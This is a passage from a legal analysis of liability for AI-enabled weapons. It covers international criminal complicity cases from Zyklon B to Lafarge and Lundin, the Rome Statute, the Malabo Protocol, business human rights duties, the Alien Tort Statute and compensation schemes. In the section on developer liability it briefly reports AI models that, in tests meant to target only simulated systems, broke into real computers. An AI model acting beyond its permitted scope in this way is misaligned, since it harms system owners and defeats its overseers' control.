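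Suppliers can reasonably answer that they are deciding only what to sell. An engine maker may decline to sell an engine for high-altitude use if it thinks the engine will fail there, and an AI developer often knows more than the buyer about when a model fails. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company may also doubt that a use is lawful, and the customer's promise to obey the law doesn't resolve that doubt. Seventeen former national security officials warned the D.C. Circuit that no company could keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

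These positions conflict less than they appear to in the lawsuits. A government can decline to buy a model because of its restrictions, and the company can still refuse to remove them. Lin thought the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The serious problems arise when a government punishes a company beyond ending the purchase, or when a company can stop an operation already under way. The argument from democracy would be stronger if Congress had voted on either of Anthropic's two limits, but the "any lawful use" clause came from a cabinet secretary's memorandum. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, which would apply to every supplier and mean the question was no longer settled in private negotiations.

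### Seats for companies in international bodies

In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman sees the growing power of technology companies as a threat to public control. He thinks debates about AI pay too much attention to rivalry between countries and too little to who gains, who loses and who decides. He warns of a "digital oligarchy" displacing the international institutions that states built in the twentieth century.

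Ian Bremmer, who runs the political consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, start from a similar diagnosis in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023) but want companies to help make the rules. They argue that technology companies already exercise a kind of sovereignty in the digital world, because they control the computing power and the models and decide how both can be used. They conclude that agreements among governments alone would fail. Their plan includes a scientific panel modelled on the UN's climate panel, an arrangement to prevent an arms race between the United States and China, and a board to respond to AI crises, modelled on the one that monitors global finance. Bremmer and Suleyman concede that companies lack the legitimacy governments can claim from elections or public service, but see no workable alternative to including them.

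Critics object that this rewards companies for acquiring power they don't have to answer for. The largest companies would get the seats, and they could favour rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Suleyman was running an AI company, Inflection AI, when he and Bremmer published the essay, so he was proposing a seat for firms like his own. A seat could also give companies rights and influence before it gave them duties, which is the danger Alvarez saw in calling them subjects of international law.

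Companies can still influence negotiations that exclude them, however. American drug companies lobbied against inspections for biological weapons, while chemical manufacturers helped make inspections for chemical weapons workable. Governments can use companies' expertise without giving them a vote. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, admits companies to its technical work but leaves treaty decisions to states.

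The International Labour Organization goes further and gives employers a vote. Since 1919, each member state has sent four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes separately. This gives employers power, but workers have the same number of votes. An AI body that copied this arrangement would need delegates for the people AI weapons might harm, and it is not obvious who would choose those delegates.

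A reasonable arrangement for weapons would let developers give evidence and comment on drafts, require them in return to report dangerous incidents, and allow only states to vote. It would still miss the small company in State A and the person in State B, because neither would be invited. Large developers might not speak freely. A company that sells to its own government and has seen what happened to Anthropic has a reason to keep quiet when that government opposes a limit on weapons.

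## Criminal liability for developers, executives and companies

A criminal court can try people who would never take part in a negotiation, including the staff of a small company in State A and the person in State B. Since 1945, courts have convicted several businessmen for supplying governments and armed groups that committed atrocities. But prosecutors have to connect the supplier to a particular crime and prove what the supplier knew, and an AI developer's connection to the crime is usually much less direct than that of someone who sells poison gas.

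### Whom the International Criminal Court can try

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries cases of genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression under a 1998 treaty, the Rome Statute. Article 25 gives it jurisdiction over "natural persons" only, so it can try a chief executive but not the company. During the negotiations, France proposed that the ICC should try companies as well, but the delegates ran out of time to agree on a text, and many came from countries that did not prosecute companies.

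The ICC can normally act only if the crime took place in a member state or the suspect is a citizen of one. The United States, China and Russia are not members. An American developer could still face charges over an attack in a member state, but the American government rejects the court's jurisdiction over its citizens, and in 2025 it imposed sanctions on ICC judges and prosecutors.

Somebody who supplies a weapon but does not use it would usually be liable, if at all, as an accomplice. Under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, an accomplice is liable only if they help "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and providing the means counts as help. On the ordinary reading, a dealer who sells rifles to a militia, knows it will shoot prisoners and cares only about the money does not have that purpose. Some lawyers think judges could infer the purpose from a sale made with full knowledge,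 but the ICC has never tried an outside supplier, so nobody knows when its judges would draw that inference.

Prosecutors could also use Article 25(3)(d), which covers a person who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. It is enough that the person knows the group intends to commit the crime. In 2014 the ICC used this clause to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, partly because he had helped to get weapons to the men who attacked the village of Bogoro. A foreign seller could more easily deny knowing what a group intended than Katanga, who was close to the militia and knew about the planned attack.

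Other tribunals have required only knowledge. In 1998 judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an accomplice need not want the crime to happen, as long as he knows that his acts assist it and his help has a substantial effect. The Special Court for Sierra Leone applied a similar rule to Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had sent arms and ammunition to rebels in Sierra Leone. Its appeal judges upheld his fifty-year sentence in 2013.

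The Yugoslav tribunal briefly made the test harder to meet. In February 2013 it acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav army, because the prosecution had not shown that he "specifically directed" his aid at crimes. Another of its panels rejected that requirement less than a year later. The requirement would have protected most sellers of dual-use goods, because they rarely direct their goods toward a particular use.

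Requiring purpose has merit because a knowledge test could deter honest traders. Almost anyone who sells fuel, trucks or software in a country at war knows that some of it may help somebody commit a crime. But a purpose requirement also protects sellers who know exactly what their customer is doing and carry on selling. The supplier cases suggest that courts can distinguish these two groups reasonably well without examining the seller's purpose.

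### From Zyklon B to Sudan

| Case | Charge | Mental element | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zyklon B, British military court, 1946 | Supplying gas to kill Allied nationals in concentration camps | Knowledge that the gas was for killing people | Two death sentences, one acquittal |
| IG Farben, American tribunal, 1947–48 | Aggressive war, plunder, slave labour and mass murder, including the supply of Zyklon B | For the gas, knowledge of its use; for the war, knowledge of Hitler's plans | 13 of 23 defendants guilty, none over the war or the gas |
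| Krupp, American tribunal, 1947–48 | Aggressive war, plunder and slave labour | For slave labour, willing use of it, not mere submission to government pressure | 11 of 12 defendants guilty, none over making weapons |
| Frans van Anraat, Dutch courts, 2005–09 | Complicity in war crimes and genocide | For war crimes, acceptance of a considerable chance that Iraq would make and use poison gas | Sixteen and a half years for war crimes; acquittal on genocide |
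| Lafarge, French court, 2026 | Financing terrorism and breaking sanctions | For the financing, knowledge that a terrorist organisation would use the money for terrorist acts | Company and eight people guilty; all have appealed |
| Lundin, Swedish court, since 2023 | Complicity in grave war crimes | Alleged understanding of, or indifference to, how the army would fight | Judgment due on 17 February 2027 |

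Bruno Tesch's firm sold Zyklon B, a dual-use product, to kill lice and other pests, and sent large amounts to Auschwitz. Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, denied knowing that the SS used it on people, but an employee testified to reading a travel report in which Tesch described advising on that use. A British court sentenced both men to death. It acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, after the court's legal adviser explained that knowledge alone could not make him guilty if he could not influence or stop the deliveries. An engineer at an AI company who had no control over its sales could make the same defence.

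The managers of IG Farben were less directly involved in supplying Zyklon B. Their company owned a large share of Degesch, which controlled production of the gas, and three of them sat on Degesch's supervisory board. The American judges acquitted them on this point because the evidence did not show that they had much influence over Degesch or knew much about what customers did with the gas. A board member who learns little about the product is therefore legally safer than a small owner who writes his own travel reports.

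Alfried Krupp's firm made guns and tanks for Germany, but the tribunal that tried him would not punish an industrialist merely for building weapons for an aggressor. It dismissed the charge of aggressive war before the defence had presented its case, and convicted him of plunder and of using slave labour in his factories. It sentenced him to twelve years in prison and confiscated his property, but in 1951 the American high commissioner released him and gave the property back.

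Van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Textile and ink makers use this chemical, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians. The Dutch courts did not believe he thought it was for textiles, because he had bought far too much, concealed its destination, and kept supplying it after newspapers reported the gas attacks. But they acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution could not prove he knew the Iraqi leaders intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. His case is the closest precedent for a private developer, since he worked alone, in a neutral country, with goods that had a lawful use.

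### Lafarge and Lundin

The French cement company Lafarge opened a plant at Jalabiya in northern Syria in 2010, shortly before the civil war. It kept the plant running by paying Islamic State, the al-Nusra Front and a third armed group, through intermediaries, to let its lorries and workers pass. Prosecutors began two cases over these payments, and the cases have reached different stages.

In 2019 a Paris court dropped the charge that Lafarge was complicit in crimes against humanity, reasoning that the company wanted to keep making cement and did not want to be associated with Islamic State's crimes. The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, overturned that ruling in its *Decision* (2021). It held that an accomplice does not have to belong to the criminal organisation, support its plan or approve of its crimes. He only has to know that others are committing or will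 commit a crime against humanity, and that his help makes it easier. The court added that this applies to companies too. Eurojust's *National Jurisprudence summary* notes that the court treated the wish to do business as a motive, which is irrelevant to intent.

Much of the evidence came from Lafarge itself. Its security committee for Syria met every week, and its minutes from September 2013 recorded that it was becoming hard to operate without negotiating with groups that the United States and international organisations classed as terrorists. The investigation into complicity in crimes against humanity was still open in April 2026, according to *Lafarge convicted of financing terrorism in Syria* (2026), a statement by ECCHR, one of the organisations that brought the original complaint.

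In the other case, on financing terrorism, the Paris Criminal Court ruled on 13 April 2026 that Lafarge had paid almost €5.6 million to the three groups. According to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), the company's lawyers had described the payments as extortion, but the judges thought it could have closed the plant. They sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and his former deputy, Christian Herrault, to five. According to Swissinfo's *Lafarge appeals conviction for financing terrorism*, Lafarge and all eight other defendants have appealed, so the convictions are not final.

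The French court fined Lafarge €1.125 million, the maximum for the offence, and imposed a customs fine of €4.57 million that the company shares with four former executives. When Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 over some of the same facts, it agreed to pay about $778 million. A fine the size of the French one would have little effect on a leading AI company, but whoever runs the company would have a strong reason to avoid a prison sentence.

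The Lundin case tests how far complicity extends when a company supplies no weapons. Ian Lundin was chief executive of the Swedish firm Lundin Oil from 1998 to 2002, and Alex Schneiter was its vice president. According to Africanews' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan* (2026), prosecutors accuse them of asking Sudan's government to make its army responsible for security at an oil field. The army and an allied militia then took the area by bombing it from transport planes, shooting civilians from helicopters and burning crops. Prosecutors say the two men understood that the army would fight unlawfully, or were at least indifferent to it. Both deny the charges.

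The prosecutors want ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter. When the trial opened in September 2023, TRT World's *Two oil executives go on trial in Sweden for 'war crimes'* reported that they also wanted the company to pay a fine of 3 million kronor and forfeit 1.4 billion kronor (about $127 million) in profit. The hearings ended in May 2026. Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026) announces that the court postponed its ruling from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027 because it needed more time to write the judgment.

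By then, more than seventeen years will have passed since the Dutch Supreme Court closed the van Anraat case, and almost twenty-four since the last of the events in Sudan.

 An AI company may have merged, moved or closed before a case this slow reaches judgment.

### Why AI developers are hard to convict

Developing a weapon is not usually an international crime. The Rome Statute punishes certain uses of weapons, so a prosecutor has to wait until somebody commits a crime and then connect the developer to it. National laws against making chemical and biological weapons apply before anybody gets hurt, but few countries have a comparable offence for targeting software.

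General models also have too many users for a developer to know what each one is doing. Tesch and van Anraat each had a customer whose conduct they could learn about, whereas the developer of a popular model knows only that some of its millions of users will probably do harm, which is not knowledge of a crime. The Rome Statute normally requires awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and ICC judges have read this as close to certainty. Prosecution is easier under Dutch law, where awareness of a considerable chance is enough.

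A developer that runs its own model may learn much more. If its safety staff notice that a customer is planning attacks on civilians and a manager decides to keep the account open, the company's position starts to resemble van Anraat's. A firm that monitors its users carefully therefore collects evidence against itself, which it could avoid by publishing its model and ignoring how people use it. Courts in many countries treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which removes some of the advantage of ignoring misuse, but they have to find that the firm suspected something specific and chose not to check.

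The relevant facts may be spread among people in a company who do not put them together, as happened at OpenAI before it recognised a break-in by its own models. Traditional English law requires a senior person to have had the guilty mind. This favours large companies, where senior people know less about daily work. In 1987 an American appeals court let a jury add together what different employees of the Bank of New England knew. Australia's federal criminal code goes further and lets prosecutors rely on a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence.

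The break-ins during tests raise a different difficulty because no person intended them. Hacking laws generally punish intentional access to somebody else's computer. The staff who started the tests meant the models to attack only simulated targets, and a court cannot try a model. Prosecutors would need an offence based on recklessness or negligence, such as running a dangerous test without adequate containment.

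Developers can still be criminally liable for software they publish, however. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, a developer of Tornado Cash, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. Tornado Cash hides the origin of cryptocurrency, and its developers argued that it ran automatically and that they could not control who used it. The judges responded that it worked as Pertsev and his colleagues had designed it. Pertsev appealed. His case is a limited guide to AI weapons because laundering laws specifically forbid hiding the origin of money, whereas following a person with a camera is lawful in many settings.

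### The engineer, the executive and the person who adapted the model

In the invented case, the fighters who launched the drones at the town and the commanders who ordered the attack committed a war crime if they intended to hit civilians, even though software steered the drones. If State C belongs to the ICC, the court could try them and any accomplice, including foreigners.

The engineer in State A is very unlikely to be guilty. She helped build software that follows a target, knew nothing of the armed group and probably had no say in the release. Like Drosihn, she might escape liability even if she had guessed how somebody would use it. Her position would change if the group had told her what it planned and asked for help, and she had sent it a corrected version.

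The executive who approved the release had the power that the engineer lacked. But he did not act for the purpose of facilitating an attack, so Article 25(3)(c) does not apply, and he knew of no group whose intention he could share or serve. A prosecutor using the Dutch standard could argue that anybody who offers drone-targeting software to the whole world accepts a considerable chance of such an attack. I expect most judges would find that argument insufficient on its own.

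 Van Anraat had one customer, whose gas attacks were in the newspapers.

After the first attack, the executive can no longer say that he did not foresee later ones. If he reads reports that the group is using his model against civilians, and the company keeps publishing improved versions that the group downloads, a court applying the French test could find that he knew of the crimes and made them easier. He might reply that the group could have used another model. This argument would help State A against a claim for compensation, but it helps an accomplice much less, because his assistance only has to have a substantial effect on the crime, even if the crime would have been possible without it.

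The person in State B is the easiest to convict, although the facts do not establish how the group got the adapted model. If he sent it to the group knowing that it attacked towns, he is an accomplice under the knowledge test and probably under Article 25(3)(d). If he believed the group would attack only soldiers, he did not knowingly assist a war crime, but State B could still prosecute him under its terrorism or arms laws. If he posted the model on a public forum and the group found it there, he could use much the same defence as the executive, although, unlike the executive, he had made the software steer drones into people.

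### Companies as defendants

The Malabo Protocol, which the African Union adopted in 2014, would make it easier to prosecute the company itself. It would give a planned African court jurisdiction over fourteen crimes, including war crimes, terrorism and mercenarism, and Article 46C extends this jurisdiction to legal persons other than states.

Article 46C also allows a court to infer a company's intention from its policy, if a policy is the most reasonable explanation of what the company did. The court may find that the company knew something even if the information was divided among its employees, and "constructive" knowledge, meaning what the company ought to have known, is enough. If one employee in State A had noticed downloads from the war zone, and another had received a message asking whether the model worked on crowds, the court could find that the company knew both facts.

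Critics can fairly object that combining what different employees knew would convict a company of knowing something that none of them understood. But a company decides how warnings are shared internally, and should not benefit from keeping them apart. That argument is persuasive for a large developer with a safety department, though rather harsh on a firm of six people. A sensible court would also ask how obvious the connection between the warnings was.

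The Malabo Protocol is not in force. It needs fifteen ratifications, and Legalbrief reported that fourteen more were needed after Angola became the first country to ratify. In *PATROL-AFRICA ‘regrets dismal ratification’ of the Malabo Protocol* (2024), a campaign group urged other governments to follow Angola. The African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, with entries updated in June 2026, still gives no date of entry into force. Critics outside governments oppose the protocol partly because it gives serving heads of state and senior officials immunity from the new court, so the court could try a serving president's arms supplier but not the president.

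The International Law Commission's 2019 draft on crimes against humanity takes a milder approach. Article 6(8) requires each state to establish the liability of legal persons "where appropriate" and subject to its national law. This liability may be criminal, civil or administrative, so countries that do not prosecute companies could accept the draft without changing their legal principles, but a reluctant government could also do very little to comply. Sadat (2026), in *ABILA Study Group Compilation 1.3*, describes a four-year process, starting on 19 January 2026, to prepare and negotiate a treaty from this draft.

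A crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, so one drone attack on one town would probably not qualify. The draft would matter more for a company that kept supplying a government or armed group through a long campaign.

### The Harvard Sussex draft

Neither text makes it a crime to develop a weapon. A draft convention from the Harvard Sussex Program, an academic project on chemical and biological weapons, would make it a crime to develop those weapons. Meselson and Robinson (2004) explain in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* that the draft was meant to fill a gap in the existing treaties, which contain no rules on extradition and do not require a government to prosecute a foreigner who made these weapons elsewhere and is later found within its borders.

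Under Article I of the *Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Developing* such weapons, a person commits an offence by knowingly developing, producing, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using one. Helping, ordering, attempting, threatening and building a factory for the purpose are also offences. "Person" includes a company where national law allows companies to be criminally responsible. A defendant can plead that he reasonably believed the convention did not prohibit his conduct, but not that he was following orders or his own country's law.

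A state that found a suspect on its territory would have to extradite him or submit the case to its prosecutors, wherever the offence took place. Governments already accept this duty for aircraft hijackers and torturers. It would be the most useful part of the draft for privately developed weapons, because a developer could not escape by moving to another member state and prosecutors could act before an attack.

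The same approach could work for AI, but criminal law needs a clear list of forbidden acts so that people can tell beforehand what is a crime. Article 22 of the Rome Statute therefore requires judges to interpret offences strictly and not extend them by analogy. The Harvard Sussex draft could take its definitions from existing treaties, but no treaty defines AI weapons, and an offence of "developing an AI weapon" would cover much lawful work.

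Part of the objection can be met by listing acts instead of technologies. A short list might include:

- supplying targeting software to an armed group, knowing that it attacks civilians
- adapting a model, without a government's authority, so that a weapon selects and attacks people
- giving someone an AI system, knowing that he will use it to disable a hospital or a power station

The word "knowingly" would protect a developer whose model a stranger misused, and the defence of reasonable belief would protect most researchers. The chemical treaty shows that a purpose test can be clear enough to enforce. But a prosecutor would have to rely on messages, payments and changes to the code, because there would be no suspicious quantity like the one in van Anraat's case.

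In the invented case, a convention limited to these acts would cover the person in State B as soon as he finished adapting the model, before any drone flew. It would not cover the engineer, and it would cover the executive only if he kept supplying the group after learning what it did. Governments that wanted to punish the original release would have to add an offence of recklessly publishing targeting software, and the dispute over clarity would be hardest to settle for that offence.

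Governments have still not turned the Harvard Sussex draft into a treaty, although almost all of them already condemn the weapons it covers. The Netherlands presented the draft to a European Union working group in January 2002, and Britain said later that year that it was ready to see the proposal taken forward.

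## Civil liability and human rights duties of companies

People injured in the attack on the town, and the families of the dead, could sue for damages without waiting for a prosecutor. A civil court usually has to find only that a claim is more likely true than not, and it can order a company to pay without proof that anybody meant harm. But victims of weapons rarely win money from the manufacturers. Standards of conduct for weapons companies are mostly voluntary, and in June 2026 the US Supreme Court closed the best-known route for foreign victims of human rights abuses.

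### The UN Guiding Principles

After the draft Norms of 2003 failed, John Ruggie gave up on direct legal duties for companies and wrote the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, and companies have a "responsibility" to respect human rights. Ruggie chose the word "responsibility" because the principles do not legally bind companies.

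A company's responsibilities depend on its part in the harm. If it causes or contributes to an abuse, it should stop and help repair the damage. If its product is linked to the abuse only through a customer, it should use whatever influence it has over that customer. For example, a firm that adjusts targeting software for a militia it knows is shooting prisoners contributes to the killings, whereas a firm whose ordinary camera turns up in the militia's drone is probably only linked to them.

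Human rights due diligence is the process by which a company assesses the risk that it will harm human rights, acts to prevent that harm, checks whether its actions worked and reports on them publicly. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of experts, expects "enhanced" due diligence from companies that send arms to parties to a conflict. According to the UN human rights office (OHCHR) report *Impact of arms transfers on human rights* (2025), this due diligence continues after delivery, for as long as the company trains the buyer's staff or repairs the weapons.

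The maker of an AI-guided drone would therefore examine the buyer's record and test how often the software mistakes civilians for fighters in the places where the buyer will use it. The contract could forbid resale and require reports of attacks that went wrong. Arms companies say they cannot know what their customers do, but Baydas (2025) replies in *Human Rights Due Diligence Within the Arms Industry* that long support contracts keep them in regular contact with the user. This argument should be stronger for AI weapons, because recognition software needs frequent updates and the maker can withhold the next one. But some suppliers hand over a model and then see nothing of how it is used, as Anthropic did with Claude at the Pentagon.

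A company that publishes a model has no customer to monitor, so it has to do nearly all of this work before release. It would mainly need to test how much effort it takes to adapt the model to target people. If a hobbyist could make that change in a weekend, a company that follows the Guiding Principles should keep the model closed or remove the targeting capability.

Few arms makers come close to meeting this standard. OHCHR cites a review of the fifteen largest small-arms makers, which found that only one had a policy mentioning human rights. For exports, that policy left the main responsibility to "local governments".

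### Whether an export licence settles the matter

Arms companies commonly argue that they don't need to check a buyer because the government has already done so before granting an export licence. The argument has some merit, because a government has intelligence about foreign armies that no company can match, and it answers to voters for its foreign policy. A firm that refuses a sale its government has approved may also lose the business to a less careful rival and annoy the government, its largest customer.

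The UN human rights office and the Working Group say that a company's responsibility is separate from the state's and applies whatever the state does. There is good evidence that licensing alone is not enough. Norway's state auditors found many licence applications with no sign that officials had assessed them, and some countries grant licences that last for years without review. UN experts concluded that due diligence by a Brazilian firearms maker would have revealed suspicious features of an order and could have stopped weapons from reaching Yemen.

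Baydas also argues that careful firms gain an advantage with investors and employees. This is less convincing, since OHCHR reports that some European funds with social and environmental criteria have started to include arms makers. A better example is the Japanese trading company Itochu, which cancelled a memorandum with the Israeli arms maker Elbit in 2024, although Japan's defence ministry had requested the agreement.

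A licence's effect in court is less clear. Baydas writes that it does not protect a company from civil or criminal liability, and permission to export does not normally cancel duties to other people. But very few courts have had to decide this for an arms maker. In the Cisco case, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, stressed that US Commerce Department rules had permitted the company's sales to Chinese police. The Supreme Court ruled for Cisco on other grounds. A developer that publishes its model without a licence cannot use this argument, because no official examined the risk.

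### Binding rules in 2026

In 2014, Ecuador and South Africa persuaded the Human Rights Council to start negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights. Five drafts followed between 2018 and 2023 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *UN binding treaty*). Sixty-three states attended the October 2025 session (CIDSE, *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations*, 2025). The chair announced that he wanted to finish within two years (ESCR-Net, *UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights*, 2026).

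That now looks optimistic. According to *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft*, in the German newspaper taz, delegates at the October 2026 session agreed only on a new timetable, with another draft due in February. The United States has left the talks. The European Union attends and makes statements but does not formally negotiate.

Two of the disputes over the treaty matter for AI weapons. China, South Africa, the Gulf states and others want it to cover only transnational companies, while the EU, Britain and Brazil want it to cover all companies. The narrower version might not cover a small firm with one office that uploads a model for worldwide use, depending on how the treaty defines "transnational". States also disagree about whether victims may sue where a company has its headquarters or only where the harm occurred. A treaty that kept the survivors in State C out of State A's courts would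 be of little use to them.

The European Union adopted a binding text, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, in 2024, but cut it back before any company had to comply. The version in force since March 2026 covers companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU. According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements*, these companies have until July 2029 to comply, and fines cannot exceed 3% of worldwide turnover. The revision also removed the common European rules on civil liability, as the law firm Noerr's *CSDDD amending directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union* explains, so victims have to rely on national law.

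The 2024 text of the directive excludes the distribution, transport and storage of weapons and dual-use goods that are subject to export controls. This is narrower than Baydas's claim that the directive excludes the arms sector. An arms company large enough to qualify still has duties for its own operations and its suppliers, so it must check who mined the metal in a drone, but not where a distributor sends the drone. The 2026 revision was meant to lighten companies' duties, so it probably did not add one for arms distribution. Even without the exclusion, the rules on distribution would not cover how an army uses the drone.

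The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD)* calls the revision a "massive rollback" but the directive still a landmark. Both descriptions fit a company like Airbus, but they mean little for a drone start-up, which will seldom reach the directive's threshold of 5,000 employees. Some national laws go further. France's 2017 duty of vigilance law lets people sue a large company whose poor planning led to their injuries, but it has no established record against arms makers.

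### Foreign victims in American courts

The Alien Tort Statute, a US law from 1789, lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. It was rarely used until 1980, when an appeals court allowed a suit over torture abroad. Foreign victims of human rights abuses sued under it for decades afterward. Companies later became frequent defendants, and the Supreme Court then narrowed the statute case by case.

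| Case | Claim | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Kiobel, 2013 | Oil companies helped Nigeria's government to abuse protesters | The statute does not cover violations outside the United States |
| Jesner, 2018 | A Jordanian bank helped to finance terrorist attacks | Victims cannot sue foreign companies under the statute |
| Nestlé, 2021 | Food companies aided child slavery on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast | General business decisions in the United States are not a sufficient connection |
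| Cisco, 2026 | A technology company built surveillance tools that China used to persecute a religious group | Courts may not create any new claims under the statute |

In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al.*, practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China suppresses, alleged that Cisco had developed technology that allowed the Chinese authorities to identify and arrest them. On 23 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that only Congress can create a right to sue over violations of international law, partly because such suits can damage foreign relations. The Court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act applies to people who subject somebody to torture, but not to those who help them do so.

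The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) concludes that the ruling in effect overturns the 2004 decision that had left a little room for claims under the statute. The ruling also removes most of the basis for suits like the one Yemeni citizens filed in 2023 against Lockheed, General Dynamics and Raytheon, accusing them of aiding war crimes by arming the Saudi-led coalition. The title of the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) is accurate, but companies can still face ordinary negligence claims under US state law, and WhatsApp won its case against NSO under hacking and contract law.

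### The government contractor defence

A company that builds weapons for the American military has further protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that only the manufacturer knew about. The case concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash, allegedly because the escape hatch opened the wrong way.

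An AI developer might have trouble meeting the first condition. Officials can specify a drone's range or the width of a hatch, but nobody writes precise specifications for how a trained model distinguishes a soldier from a farmer. A drawback of the condition about warnings is that a developer that tests less has fewer known dangers to disclose.

The makers of weapons that kill foreigners in combat can raise a broader defence. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the victims' families sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, and the families got nothing from the companies. The court reasoned that forces in combat owe no duty of care to the people they fire at, and that the manufacturers should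 have the same protection. Later courts have disagreed about how far that protection covers contractors, but the facts of the case are close to what critics of autonomous weapons fear.

### Proof of causation

Victims also have to prove that the company caused their injuries. Weapons exports are usually secret, so victims may not know who supplied the weapon. Five people from Gaza asked a Berlin court to stop German arms exports to Israel, and learned only from the proceedings that the weapons had already left. Their later request for notice of new licences also failed, according to OHCHR. Arms makers can make causation harder to prove by spreading production over subsidiaries and licensed factories in several countries.

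To trace the software, investigators have to show which model guided the drone. If a memory card survives the explosion, they can compare the parameters on it with those of published models, since an adapted model usually still resembles the original. If not, their only evidence may be a witness or a chat log.

Even when the product is known, a criminal's deliberate act comes between the company and the victim. The family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017 sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, alleging that Islamic State had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2023 because offering the same service to everybody did not amount to knowingly giving substantial help to the attack. The developer of an open-weight model could make almost the same argument, but it would be weaker for targeting software than for a general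 chatbot, because software built to guide a drone into a target has far fewer harmless uses.

### War torts

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay compensation when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person had intended it. She called these wrongs "war torts". An autonomous weapon might destroy a school bus without anyone intending it or acting recklessly, so a criminal court would have nobody to convict. Under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, a court can order compensation even if nobody had a guilty mind.

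In 2022 Crootof extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful harm. The law of war permits an attack that kills bystanders if their deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage, and it gives their families no right to compensation. Under her proposal, the attacking state would have to pay the families whether or not it broke the law.

The United States already pays compensation in some cases. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on the airliner, without accepting legal liability. Crootof's proposal would make such payments a legal duty. Victims would no longer need to prove what a commander knew, and governments would have a financial reason to test autonomous weapons properly before using them. A government could also recover part of the cost from the manufacturer through its contracts, so a private developer might bear some of it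 without being a party to any treaty or claim.

Critics worry that a rich army would treat the payments as a price for killing civilians. That risk seems smaller than they fear, because war crimes would remain crimes and armies now usually pay nothing. A bigger problem is that governments have little apparent reason to agree. The states that fight most often would pay most, and they are among those resisting far milder rules in Geneva.

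The larger problem for privately developed weapons is that war torts make the state that uses the weapon pay. If an armed group uses it, victims would need a claim against the group, which may have no assets that a court can reach.

### What an oil tanker convention would mean for AI

Treaties on oil spills and nuclear accidents put the cost on the private operator. Under the 1992 convention on oil pollution, the owner of a tanker is liable even if nobody was careless. In return, the owner's liability is capped unless the owner caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance, and victims can sue the insurer directly.

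The limit depends on the ship's size, and the convention states it in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth roughly $1.40. The owner of a tanker of up to 5,000 gross tons is liable for at most 4.51 million SDR. Each further ton adds 631 SDR, up to a maximum of 89.77 million. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the calculation is:

4,510,000 + (95,000 × 631) = 64,455,000 SDR, or about $90 million.

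Suppose the spill does 300 million SDR of damage. The owner's insurer pays the first 64.5 million. An international fund, financed by companies that receive oil by sea, then raises the total to 203 million. In countries that have joined a supplementary fund, which has a ceiling of 750 million, victims also receive the remaining 97 million. Elsewhere, they each get about two thirds of their losses.

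Liability limits can be too low to cover the damage. When the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the rules of the time made about €172 million available for compensation, including about €23 million from the owner. Spanish courts later put the damage well above €1 billion. The nuclear conventions have the same weakness. One of them requires European reactor operators to cover at least €700 million, but compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has exceeded ¥10 trillion (tens of billions of euros), although Japan was outside these conventions at the time.

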